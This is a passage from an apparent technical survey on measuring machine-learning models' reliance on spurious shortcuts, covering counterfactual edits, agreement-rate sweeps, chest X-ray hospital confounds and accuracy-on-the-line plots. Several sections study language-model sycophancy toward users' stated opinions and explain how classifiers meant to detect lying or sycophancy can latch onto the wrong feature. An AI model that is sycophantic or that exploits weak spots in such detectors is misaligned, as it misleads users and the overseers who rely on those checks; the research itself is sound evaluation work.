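At q = 0.8 the condition fails, because colour then helps to predict the label. Averaging out the colour would remove useful information, so the last term no longer measures an avoidable error. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own data, where the features that change when they stretch the function also contain information that remains valid. The formula applies only to the information that doesn't remain valid.

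### Faulty edits

These tests can mislead if an edit changes more than the shortcut or fails to change the shortcut at all. Recolouring a digit changes only its colour, but using an image generator to replace a photograph's background can cause either mistake. Changing too much can make the model appear to rely on the shortcut more than it does, while leaving the shortcut in place can make it appear to rely on it less.

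Failed edits make a model look more robust than it is. When Alavi used generated edits on the bird images and on a similar dataset of cars, an automatic checker accepted many that barely changed the background. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits actually switched the background type. If 30% of the edits work and the model changes its prediction on 40% of those, the measured flip rate is only 12%.

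Edits that damage the core feature usually make a model look less robust, since a good model should change its answer when the bird changes. Someone has to inspect a random sample of the accepted edits to catch them. If a share δ of the edits is faulty, the flip rate on the valid ones is at most the measured rate divided by 1 − δ. With a measured rate of 5% and δ = 10%, that is at most 5.6%, and it could be zero if every flip came from a faulty edit. Even if a sample of 50 contains no faulty edits, the fault rate could still be nearly 6%. The checker can also bias the result if it tends to reject valid edits that change predictions.

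Editing can leave traces, such as blurred edges around the bird. A placebo edit helps separate the effect of these traces from the effect of the shortcut. The researcher uses the same procedure to replace one water background with another, and compares the resulting change in the model's score with the change from replacing water with land. Alavi's first version of the test used minor changes such as cropping for comparison, and it wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits as shortcuts. The test flagged none of them when it used placebo edits for comparison instead.

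Some shortcuts can't be edited cleanly. Nobody can X-ray the same patient as the other sex, and it isn't clear which parts of the image should change. Makar and D'Amour work with risk invariance partly because it avoids defining such a counterfactual. For shortcuts like this, researchers have to rely on subgroup accuracies and a reference model. They can then claim that the model performs equally well across the groups, but not that it doesn't use the patient's sex.

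## Applying the sweep to language models

A shortcut is much easier to edit when it is a sentence in a prompt than when it is a photograph's background or a patient's sex. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user, can involve such a shortcut. If a user asks a model to grade a maths solution and includes an opinion of it, the opinion may predict the right grade, but it isn't part of the mathematics.

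### Grading solutions next to an opinion

Matton and colleagues built a test around this case. They took model-written solutions to maths problems from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step as right or wrong. For each of 1,300 test problems, they used one correct and one incorrect solution. After each solution they added one of three sentences, saying that the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect, or is unsure. The model answers with a single letter, and its score is the probability it gives to the letter for "correct".

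They fine-tuned six open models, training the finished models further on this task. In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions and only 5% of the correct ones carried the opinion "incorrect". The remaining solutions were split evenly between "correct" and "unsure", so "unsure" is as good a sign of a correct solution as "correct" is, despite its wording. An example is aligned if an incorrect solution carries the opinion "incorrect" or a correct solution carries either of the other two.

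| Test set | q | Opinions on incorrect solutions (correct / incorrect / unsure) | Opinions on correct solutions (correct / incorrect / unsure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.95 | 33 / 1,235 / 32 | 618 / 65 / 617 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 325 / 650 / 325 | 325 / 650 / 325 |
| Reversed | 0.05 | 618 / 65 / 617 | 33 / 1,235 / 32 |

All three sets contain the same 2,600 solutions, and in each set half of them carry the opinion "incorrect". Only the link between opinion and correctness changes. The results below are AUROC values averaged over the six models. The first row is calculated for a model that reads only the opinion.

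| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion only | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned at 0.95 | 0.062 | 0.563 | 0.961 |
| The same models, averaged over edited prompts | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.549 | 0.948 |
| The same models, averaged over edited prompts | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.609 |

AUROC is quadratic in q, so three points determine the whole curve. For the fine-tuned models, the curve implies an AUROC of about 1 for pairs of solutions where both opinions help and about 0 where both mislead. When the two opinions point the same way, and so can't separate the pair, the AUROC is about 0.63. The models have some ability to grade mathematics, but when the two opinions differ, the models almost always follow the opinions instead.

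### Averaging over edited prompts

To produce the averaged rows, Matton and colleagues write three prompts for each solution, one with each opinion, run the model on all three and average the probabilities. The opinion in the original prompt has no effect on the result, so the curve is flat for any model, and only its level reflects how good the model is. For the fine-tuned models, averaging raises AUROC at q = 0.5 from 0.563 to 0.700. The unedited models are still better when q is above about 0.64.

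The paper proves that, under its assumptions about the data, averaging with fixed weights doesn't worsen the ranking of solutions. In an ideal fine-tuned model, the opinion adds a constant to the log-odds suggested by the solution's content. Here the constant is ln(0.475/0.025) ≈ 2.9 for "correct" and "unsure" and −2.9 for "incorrect". A solution whose content looks 50% likely to be correct therefore gets a score of 95% or 5%, depending on the opinion. Adding the same constant to every solution's log-odds can't change their order, and neither can averaging the scores over the same three constants.

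Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. Two of the three opinions push the score up, so in the ideal model the average drops below the 50% threshold only if the content alone puts the chance of correctness below about 13%. The procedure should therefore call most solutions correct. On the reversed set, averaging raised accuracy from 5.9% to only 51.9%, even though AUROC rose to 0.70. Most of the problem may be the threshold, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would conclude that the averaged models can hardly grade at all.

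Averaging also can't restore a skill that training failed to develop. The fine-tuned models in the table learned to predict the whole text, including the problem and the solution. Matton and colleagues trained a second set to predict only the answer letter. In this set, models trained on balanced data reached about 0.79, while those trained at 0.95 reached only 0.68 even with averaging. The models trained at 0.95 could get most answers from the opinion, so they presumably learned less about checking solutions.

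An appendix varies the strength of the correlation in training but tests each model on the reverse of its training rate. Models trained at 0.75 were tested at q = 0.25, where their AUROC was 0.38 after training on the whole text and 0.59 after training on the answer alone. An opinion reader would score 0.25. Because the training and test rates change together, these results are neither a training sweep nor a test sweep, and they can't be compared directly with the values at 0.95.

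### Models with an unknown training rate

The models without fine-tuning depended on the opinion nearly as much as the fine-tuned ones. Their plot can't show a training rate, because nobody outside the developers can check how often users' opinions were right in the original training data, and the developers may not have counted. A researcher can still measure the slope of such a model and mark the agreement rate expected in use instead. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) has the same problem with a correlation between sentence structure and subject area. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because it can't confirm that these models were trained on the dataset that contains the correlation.

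It is also uncertain which shortcut value goes with which label. An untuned model has had no reason to learn that "unsure" goes with correct solutions. The natural axis for such a model is the share of stated opinions that are right, but the "unsure" prompts have no place on it. Deleting them would leave correct solutions as 65% of the reversed set but only 35% of the matched one, so the researcher would have to reweight the classes before plotting accuracy.

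Untuned models may also be biased toward one answer letter. Matton and colleagues scored every prompt twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged the results. Without this step, a bias toward the letter A would look like a bias toward one of the classes.

The same six models responded very differently to another shortcut. In the second task, they classified short biographies as attorney or paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender.

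| | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned at 0.95 | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 |
| The same models, averaged over edited texts | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.912 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.949 | 0.958 |
| Not fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.789 | 0.814 |

Without fine-tuning, AUROC varied by 0.05 across the range, compared with 0.84 for the user's opinion. A flat result for one shortcut is no reason to expect the same for another, even in the same model.

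These test sets are less well controlled than the maths ones. Only 48 of the 291 paralegal biographies describe men, so the researchers had Claude Opus, a larger language model, rewrite others to change the person's gender. Judging by the group sizes, about 11% of the biographies in the matched set were edited, against 78% in the reversed set. Any trace left by editing therefore becomes more common as q falls. Editing probably explains little of the slope, because the models trained on balanced data lost only 0.02 between the two sets.

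### What two endpoints leave out

Grunenwald and colleagues found in their text experiments that IRM beat ERM when the shortcut reversed but lost to it on data like the training data. Each model's line connects its accuracies on these two test sets, which is enough if the sets differ only in the agreement rate. How closely they meet that condition depends on how the researchers created the correlation.

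The condition is easiest to meet when the label produces the shortcut. In the book reviews, for example, the researchers put the word "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the", depending on the label. To create a correlation with a hidden common cause, they replaced many training labels with the value of a hidden variable and based the inserted word on that variable. They scored the reversed test set against the original labels. If the familiar data kept the replaced labels, the two points differ in their labels as well as in the shortcut.

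For the selected news articles, the shortcut was length. In training, most articles on each of four topics came from one quarter of the length distribution. In the reversed test set, all of a topic's articles came from a distant quarter. World news articles, for instance, were mostly from the shortest quarter in training and all from the longest in the test. Longer articles give a classifier more words to work with, so some of the change in accuracy could come from a difference in difficulty rather than from the shortcut.

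The choice of settings also affects accuracy at the reversed endpoint. Grunenwald and colleagues tried four weights for IRM's penalty in 48 conditions and kept the weight that was best or nearly best on reversed data in 31 of them. That selection used knowledge of the reversal. The other weights usually beat ERM too, so the selection can't explain all of IRM's advantage.

Label noise strongly affected ERM's endpoint. With the label-based shortcut in news articles, ERM's reversed accuracy fell from 80.7% with clean labels to 30.9% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. IRM's rose from 73.3% to 80.5% with the weight the researchers chose. As the text becomes a less reliable guide to the training label, ordinary training gains more from the shortcut. The steep slope of a model trained on noisy data may therefore reflect the labels as much as the training method.

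Averaging accuracy over classes can hide a model's response to the shortcut, as it did in the film reviews with actors' names. IRM with the strongest penalty lost only 4.9 points on average when the name was misleading, but this combined a 14.8-point loss on negative reviews with a 5.1-point gain on positive ones. With a slightly weaker penalty, the effect on positive reviews was almost zero, but the loss on negative ones was still 12.4 points. Stronger penalties had reversed the effect on positive reviews without removing the dependence on names in negative ones.

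Reliance on a shortcut also varies with how easily a model can use the core feature. In the same team's experiment with gender as the shortcut, ERM's accuracy on reversed data averaged 58.4% for pairs of professions with very different biographies, such as rappers and nurses, but 28.3% for similar pairs, such as physicians and nurses.

### When two features always agree in training

Training data with no conflicting examples can't show which feature the developer intended, as in the toy task with stars and moons. In 2026, researchers used such data to measure which features of a text a classifier relies on. For example, they trained a classifier on Spanish passages containing code and English passages of prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. This corresponds to training at 1 and testing at 0 on the axis of a sweep.

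They ran such contests among 37 features, including language, capital letters, emotional tone, lying and sycophancy. Another model wrote most of the passages with the required combinations of features. The classifiers were a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on the task, and a linear probe. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged.

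The outcomes followed a simple pattern. Each feature has a strength, and the classifier favours the stronger feature by a margin close to the difference between the two strengths:

margin(A, B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

The margin is measured in log-odds and averaged over the two groups where the features disagree. The formula works like chess ratings, which predict the result of a game between two players who have never met. When a pair of features was left out of the calculation, their strengths predicted the winner 92% of the time for fine-tuning and 97% for probes.

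Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest features, while the strongest included language and a spelling style that replaces letters with digits. One classifier was fine-tuned on passages that were either emotional and false or neutral and true. Given a neutral passage in which every sentence was false, it assigned odds of about 270 to 1 that the passage belonged with the neutral, true ones.

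For probes, a short calculation explains most of this. Suppose feature A shifts the average activation by a vector a, and feature B shifts it by b. The difference between the two training classes is then a + b, and a simple probe scores new texts along that direction. A text with feature A but not B differs from the midpoint by (a − b)/2, so its score is

(a + b) · (a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the activations more. Changing the language alters nearly every word in a passage, whereas a lie can use the same vocabulary and grammar as a true statement. The size of the shift predicted fine-tuning results less well, and the researchers could not say exactly why.

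This matters for classifiers meant to catch lying or sycophancy. A developer might collect examples of sycophantic answers and find that nearly all of them respond to users seeking reassurance. A classifier trained on these examples could learn to recognise such users instead, and would then miss sycophancy towards everyone else. A random split would not reveal the mistake. Before relying on the classifier, the developer needs to test it on honest answers to users who want reassurance and sycophantic answers to users who don't.

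Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it but had little effect on probes. Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data led to correct answers on the other in 69% of cases. Most failures involved behaviours such as lying, where the gap in strength was largest. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the safety-related features, especially harmful advice, were stronger under fine-tuning.

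An AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, but at least one conclusion is, by its estimate, more likely than not to be wrong. The generated passages are the main source of doubt. If, for example, the texts meant to contain lies also differed in style, the measured strength of lying would be wrong. The ranking is best treated as a reason to test a classifier on conflicting examples, not as a prediction of what the classifier will do.

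### Counter-evidence in existing data

A researcher who can't generate passages on demand can look for conflicting examples in existing data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes possible cues, such as a negative word like "never" or "not" in the second sentence, and writes a short program to detect each one. Cues are kept only if statistical tests show that they predict a label. Negative words, for example, are more common in contradictions.

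The next step is a counter-evidence test, which measures how often the classifier predicts the cue's label on examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. The test compares this rate with the rate on examples without the cue. If a classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" for 20% of the examples with a negative word and 8% of those without one, it may be relying on the word.

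Ravuru and Srivastava examined two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and all ten cues passed this test on both. They then had a language model remove each cue while keeping the meaning, and measured the change in the classifier's confidence. This edit test confirmed nine of the cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. Conflicting examples with a cue can also differ from other examples in other ways, such as sentence length or a second cue, so a higher error rate on them is a good reason to run an edit test but can't replace it.

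The edit test can also miss real effects. The cue most strongly linked to its label, an "always" or "every" followed by a "never" or "no", failed the test on both classifiers. Yet removing it lowered confidence by 7.4 points on average, well above the 3-point threshold. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

### Shortcuts in the answers

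Some shortcuts appear in a language model's output rather than its input. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) studies them in post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and produce preferred answers. In one design, every preferred answer contains an irrelevant detail, such as a date, that the rejected answers lack. The model might learn to insert dates that nobody asked for.

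In this case, the researcher can run a training sweep, varying how often preferred answers contain a date and counting the unnecessary dates that each resulting model writes. A test sweep doesn't fit directly, because the test question contains no date whose agreement with the label the researcher could vary. A test sweep does work for a reward model, which scores finished answers, because the date is then part of its input. Ravuru and Srivastava found that preference correlates with features such as length and markdown headers in a benchmark for reward models, but they did not test whether any reward model uses these features.

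The same paper's other design restricts the training data, for instance to maths problems with answers between 1 and 5. A model may then fail on problems with larger answers. These problems are outside the training range, so they cannot be plotted on an axis of agreement rates.

### Correlations inside the prompt

A language model can also pick up a correlation from its prompt, without further training. Prompts often include a few solved examples, which may share an accidental pattern. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) tests this by planting shortcuts in the examples, and *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) treats such shortcuts as a threat to the reliability of prompting.

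*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a clear case. The prompt gave examples of bets, and the correct answers depended on each bet's expected value. Every bet with a positive expected value had won and every bet with a negative one had lost, so judging by the outcome gave the same answers. The test questions did not follow this pattern. Smaller models answered them almost at random, while larger models were better at finding the pattern, so they judged by the outcome and were consistently wrong.

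A sweep therefore has to use the same prompt at every agreement rate. If a researcher instead draws the nine examples for each prompt from the test set, the share of aligned examples in the prompt changes with q. The table gives the expected accuracy of a hypothetical model that uses only the shortcut, in whichever direction holds in most of the nine examples.

| Examples in the prompt | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 |
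|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from each test set | 90% | 66% | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| The same nine aligned examples throughout | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

In the first row, the curve is U-shaped, and accuracy is the same at both ends even though the model never uses the core feature. With a fixed prompt, the same model produces a straight line with a slope of 100 points.

Results from a single fixed prompt describe the model only when it is used with that prompt. To see how much the examples matter, a researcher can write several prompts, some with only aligned examples and some with an even mix, and plot a separate line for each. Every test question should start a new conversation, because earlier questions and answers would otherwise act as further examples.

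## When the correlation cannot be set by design

Hospital records and wildlife photographs already contain correlations that the researcher did not set. The shortcut may not be recorded in the data, and data from a new place usually differ in equipment, population and labelling habits all at once. A researcher can still build part of a sweep by choosing which records to use, as in a study of pneumonia in chest X-rays.

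### Pneumonia at two hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A network that can tell Mount Sinai images from NIH images therefore has a strong shortcut for predicting pneumonia. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of those two sources. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

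A network trained to find pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined set.

Splitting AUROC by type of pair explains the gap. About 91% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH, so 73% of all pairs match a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from NIH, and the hospital alone is enough to rank them correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, the network must rank about 98% or more of those pairs correctly. Networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, so pooling the data did little or nothing to help the network recognise pneumonia within a hospital.

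The left end of the curve depends on pairs of an NIH patient with pneumonia and a Mount Sinai patient without it, where the hospital is a misleading cue. These make up less than 2% of pairs, so we can infer almost nothing about them from the published averages. Anyone with the stored scores could calculate the AUROC on these pairs directly.

### Altering the prevalence

Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation by selecting patients. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, with 10,000 from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and trained a network on each cohort.

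| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

Because the design fixes both the disease rate and each hospital's share of the cohort, the agreement rate changes almost entirely among patients with pneumonia. In the first cohort, 99% of patients with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, but only 53% of those without it come from NIH.

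Each row of this training sweep is a different network. The test data from the same two hospitals apparently had the same imbalance as the training data, since a network that linked NIH with pneumonia would have done badly on the natural mix. The third column therefore shows the scores a developer would see after a random split, where a stronger correlation makes the model look better. The balanced network scored highest in Indiana, and it was the only one whose two scores did not differ significantly.

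The Indiana column is weaker evidence than it looks because it contains only 39 images with pneumonia, the intervals overlap heavily, and the reported tests compare the two scores within each row but do not compare rows. Indiana also has no place on the axis of agreement rates because it is a shortcut value absent from training.

The original test split could have provided a better comparison. It should contain roughly 270 NIH images with pneumonia and 5,500 Mount Sinai images without it, which is enough to score all five networks at any agreement rate.

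### Reweighting and nearly empty groups

If the records name the hospital or the scanner, a researcher can reweight the groups just as with artificial data. The cost shows up in the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each example. Take a test set with 900 aligned and 100 conflicting images. At q = 0.5 it is worth about 360 equally weighted images, and at q = 0.1 only about 123. The most unbalanced pneumonia cohorts are far worse. Only 10 of their 20,000 patients have pneumonia at the hospital where it is rare, and a test split of one fifth would contain about two of them. No weighting scheme can make two patients represent a population. The researcher should collect more cases from that group or stop the line where the effective sample becomes too small.

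Reweighting also can't separate factors that change together. The Mount Sinai patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH patients 47. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Shifting weight between the hospitals changes all of these factors at once, so the slope measures their combined effect along with any other differences between the hospitals. Comparing patients of similar age, scanned on similar machines, would narrow the possible explanations, but each extra condition leaves fewer patients in the rare groups.

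Some shortcuts are missing from the records. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell with 100% accuracy whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. They saw why only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Training a network to predict an attribute from the image is a useful check. Success shows that the information is available to a disease classifier, though not that the classifier uses it.

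### The agreement rate to expect in use

To estimate q for a planned use, a developer needs to know how common each shortcut value is and how often each label occurs with it. Unlabelled records are enough for the first, but the second requires a labelled sample from the place of use.

The Mount Sinai departments show how to do the calculation. The data include 28,841 portable images from inpatient wards, 41.1% of them with pneumonia, and 2,235 from the emergency department, 32.8% of them with pneumonia. If a model links the wards with disease, the aligned images are the sick inpatients and the healthy emergency patients:

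q = (28,841 × 0.411 + 2,235 × 0.672) / 31,076 ≈ 0.43

With such unequal groups, the neutral point is 0.42, not 0.5, so the department is a very weak shortcut, even though this looks like a reversed correlation. Ranking patients by department alone would give an AUROC of about 0.51. For the two hospitals, q is 0.81 and the neutral point is 0.68.

The usual sweep has no point that corresponds to a model that runs at only one hospital. At Mount Sinai, every patient with pneumonia would be an aligned example and every patient without pneumonia would be a conflicting one. The hospital can't help the model rank these patients because they all share it, so the relevant score is the 0.805 within Mount Sinai, not the 0.931 for the combined data.

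A single estimate of q also does not show how much q varies. The researcher can repeat the calculation for each site, or for each month of past records, and shade the resulting range on the plot, although the value of q at a future site may still fall outside it.

### Plots with one point per model

Most research on natural shifts uses a different plot, with one point for each model. The horizontal axis shows accuracy on data from the training distribution ("in-distribution"), and the vertical axis shows accuracy on data from a different distribution ("out-of-distribution").

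If the two test sets differ only in q, each point shows one model's accuracy at two values of q from its sweep. The Colored MNIST scores in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* can be used to make two such plots, one with q = 0.8 as the unfamiliar data and one with q = 0.1.

| Model | Horizontal position (q = 0.9) | Height if the shift is to q = 0.8 | Height if the shift is to q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
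| ERM | 88.6% | 79.7% | 16.4% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 72.6% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 71.1% | 68.6% |
| IRM | 71.4% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.8% | 70.4% |

Models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data when the shift is mild, but when the correlation is reversed, the best model on familiar data is by far the worst on unfamiliar data. Both plots use the same models, so an upward trend doesn't show that they ignore the shortcut.

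A larger collection of models will also vary in level. If level and slope are uncorrelated across models, the covariance between the two accuracies is

Var(level) + (q₁ − 0.5)·(q₂ − 0.5)·Var(slope)

where q₁ and q₂ are the agreement rates of the two test sets. For a reversal from 0.9 to 0.1 this becomes Var(level) − 0.16·Var(slope). Suppose the slopes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The trend then points downward only if the levels have a standard deviation below 8 points. At 16 points the correlation between the two accuracies is +0.6, even though the shortcut has reversed. If every model had the same slope, all the points would lie on a perfect upward line, however steep that slope was.

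### From one trend to several

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues made this plot famous. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern image networks, and compared their accuracies on many pairs of datasets. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100%, which made the trends straighter. A straight line explained 99.7% of the variance across 1,060 models when they plotted accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs against accuracy on a later recreation of that dataset. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing the settings, the training time or the amount of data moved models only along the line.

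They also reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) retrained the last layer of ten networks that had been trained on this dataset and differed only in their random seed. They used ten further seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. More training tended to raise accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. The effect was small, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each to respond to different features. These covered a wider range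 of accuracies. Accuracy at the new hospital now clearly fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose, often after first rising with it.

Teney and colleagues then showed how earlier work could have missed it. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical line because accuracy was similar on familiar data but varied widely at the new hospital. Studies that keep only the models with top accuracy on familiar data include only this vertical slice.

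Teney and colleagues found downward trends on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where they plotted worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis. Other pairs of datasets show no clear trend, or a flat line where no model does well on the unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with upward trends for mild shifts and downward trends when features that helped in training become misleading. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also turn the trend downward, and that larger datasets don't prevent this.

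### Benchmarks that may not test for shortcuts

If a shortcut helps in training and hurts in the test, models that use it more should gain on one axis and lose on the other. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this as a criterion for benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the strong upward trend disappears when those conditions hold. One such condition, from the same group's earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

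Their audit found that most leading datasets still have the upward trend. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that beat ERM by more than a point on average, and *Domain Generalization* (2025) cites a more recent study in which a better-tuned ERM outperformed every recent method on DomainBed. The audit offers a new explanation for why ERM is so hard to beat, since removing shortcuts does not help a method if the tests contain no harmful change in a shortcut.

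The criterion depends on which models are in the plot, since models with equal slopes give an upward trend even when the spurious correlation is reversed. Before rejecting a benchmark, researchers should include some models they expect to differ in slope, such as a reference model that cannot see the shortcut.

### Subsets where better models do worse

A dataset with an upward trend overall may still contain many examples on which the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples with a method called OODSelect, which needs no labels for the shortcut:

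1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure their accuracy on held-out familiar examples.
2. Record which of the unfamiliar examples each model gets right.
3. Give each unfamiliar example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the subset at a chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in choosing the subset.

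The table shows the largest subsets they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Unfamiliar test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
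| Animals at a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The chest X-ray result updates the pneumonia study with far more models. The team trained 1,800 networks on four public collections to distinguish images with any abnormal finding from images without one, and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.86 when all 71,433 test images were included, but −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images.

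The proportions of the two classes were nearly the same in the subset and the full set, so they can't explain the reversal. One category of problem with the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%), and the two sets also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of support devices.

A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not the size of the loss. Suppose a better model loses 2 points on 77% of the images and gains 25 points on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises by about 4 points, and a strong negative correlation on the larger group would reflect a loss of only 2 points. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes some of the best models at one hospital as the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. "Worst" here refers to average accuracy over the whole subset, so a model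 can be the worst and still be right about most of those patients.

### The case for the upward trend

The best defence of the upward trend is that natural shifts may be mild. Teney and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation that the trend appears when examples are about as likely in the unfamiliar data as in the familiar data, and a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise finds that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. If data from a model's future users differs from its training data no more than this, choosing the model with the best familiar accuracy is sensible, and protecting against a reversal lowers accuracy for no benefit.

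Subsets chosen because models fail on them may also be unrepresentative. An optimizer that picks 1,000 images out of 6,000 can choose from a huge number of subsets, and an inverse trend in the one it picks may not come from a shortcut. For example, if some test images are mislabeled, a weak model sometimes predicts the wrong label by mistake, but a strong model rarely does, so accuracy on those images falls as models improve. Teney and colleagues mention that other researchers found a subset like this, with an inverse trend, in the CIFAR-10 photographs.

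Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested for several artefacts. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. The results also held when the models used for selection and for checking came from different families, though the correlations were weaker. Another result is evidence against the labelling explanation. Models that handle both images and text, and were not trained on the familiar data, kept a strong upward trend on the selected images. If wrong labels were the main cause, the better of these models should have done worse there too.

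Their checks used new models but the same images. These checks don't show that anyone could recognise in advance which new patients belong to the subset, so they don't show how common such patients will be elsewhere. The published abstract rightly says that the upward trend "can be" an artefact of pooling different examples, where the preprint has "is often".

The two sides partly answer different questions. An upward trend is good evidence about which model will do best on average at sites like those in the benchmark, but poor evidence that a model ignores shortcuts. A large inverse subset is a strong reason to investigate. A researcher can look for a common attribute in it, label that attribute in fresh data and run an ordinary sweep over it. For the chest X-rays, support devices such as tubes would be an obvious candidate.

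### Searching for the worst shift

When the records contain many attributes, varying them one at a time misses their combinations. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a search for the most harmful combination within a family of shifts that the researcher specifies.

The running example is a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. A hospital could change its testing policy, so the method lets the probability of a test change separately for sick and healthy patients. It does this by adding a separate number δ to the log-odds of a test in each group. The method also needs a limit on the total size of the changes, because without one the worst shift is an absurd policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones.

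The average loss after a shift δ is approximately

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

Here g is the rate at which the loss changes as the shift begins, and H describes how that rate changes. Both come from the original data. For a yes-or-no attribute, g is the average covariance between the loss and the attribute among people with the same values for the attribute's causes. For example, if a model makes more errors on bald people than on others of the same age and sex, making baldness more common raises the loss. Given g and H, a standard algorithm quickly finds the worst δ within the limit.

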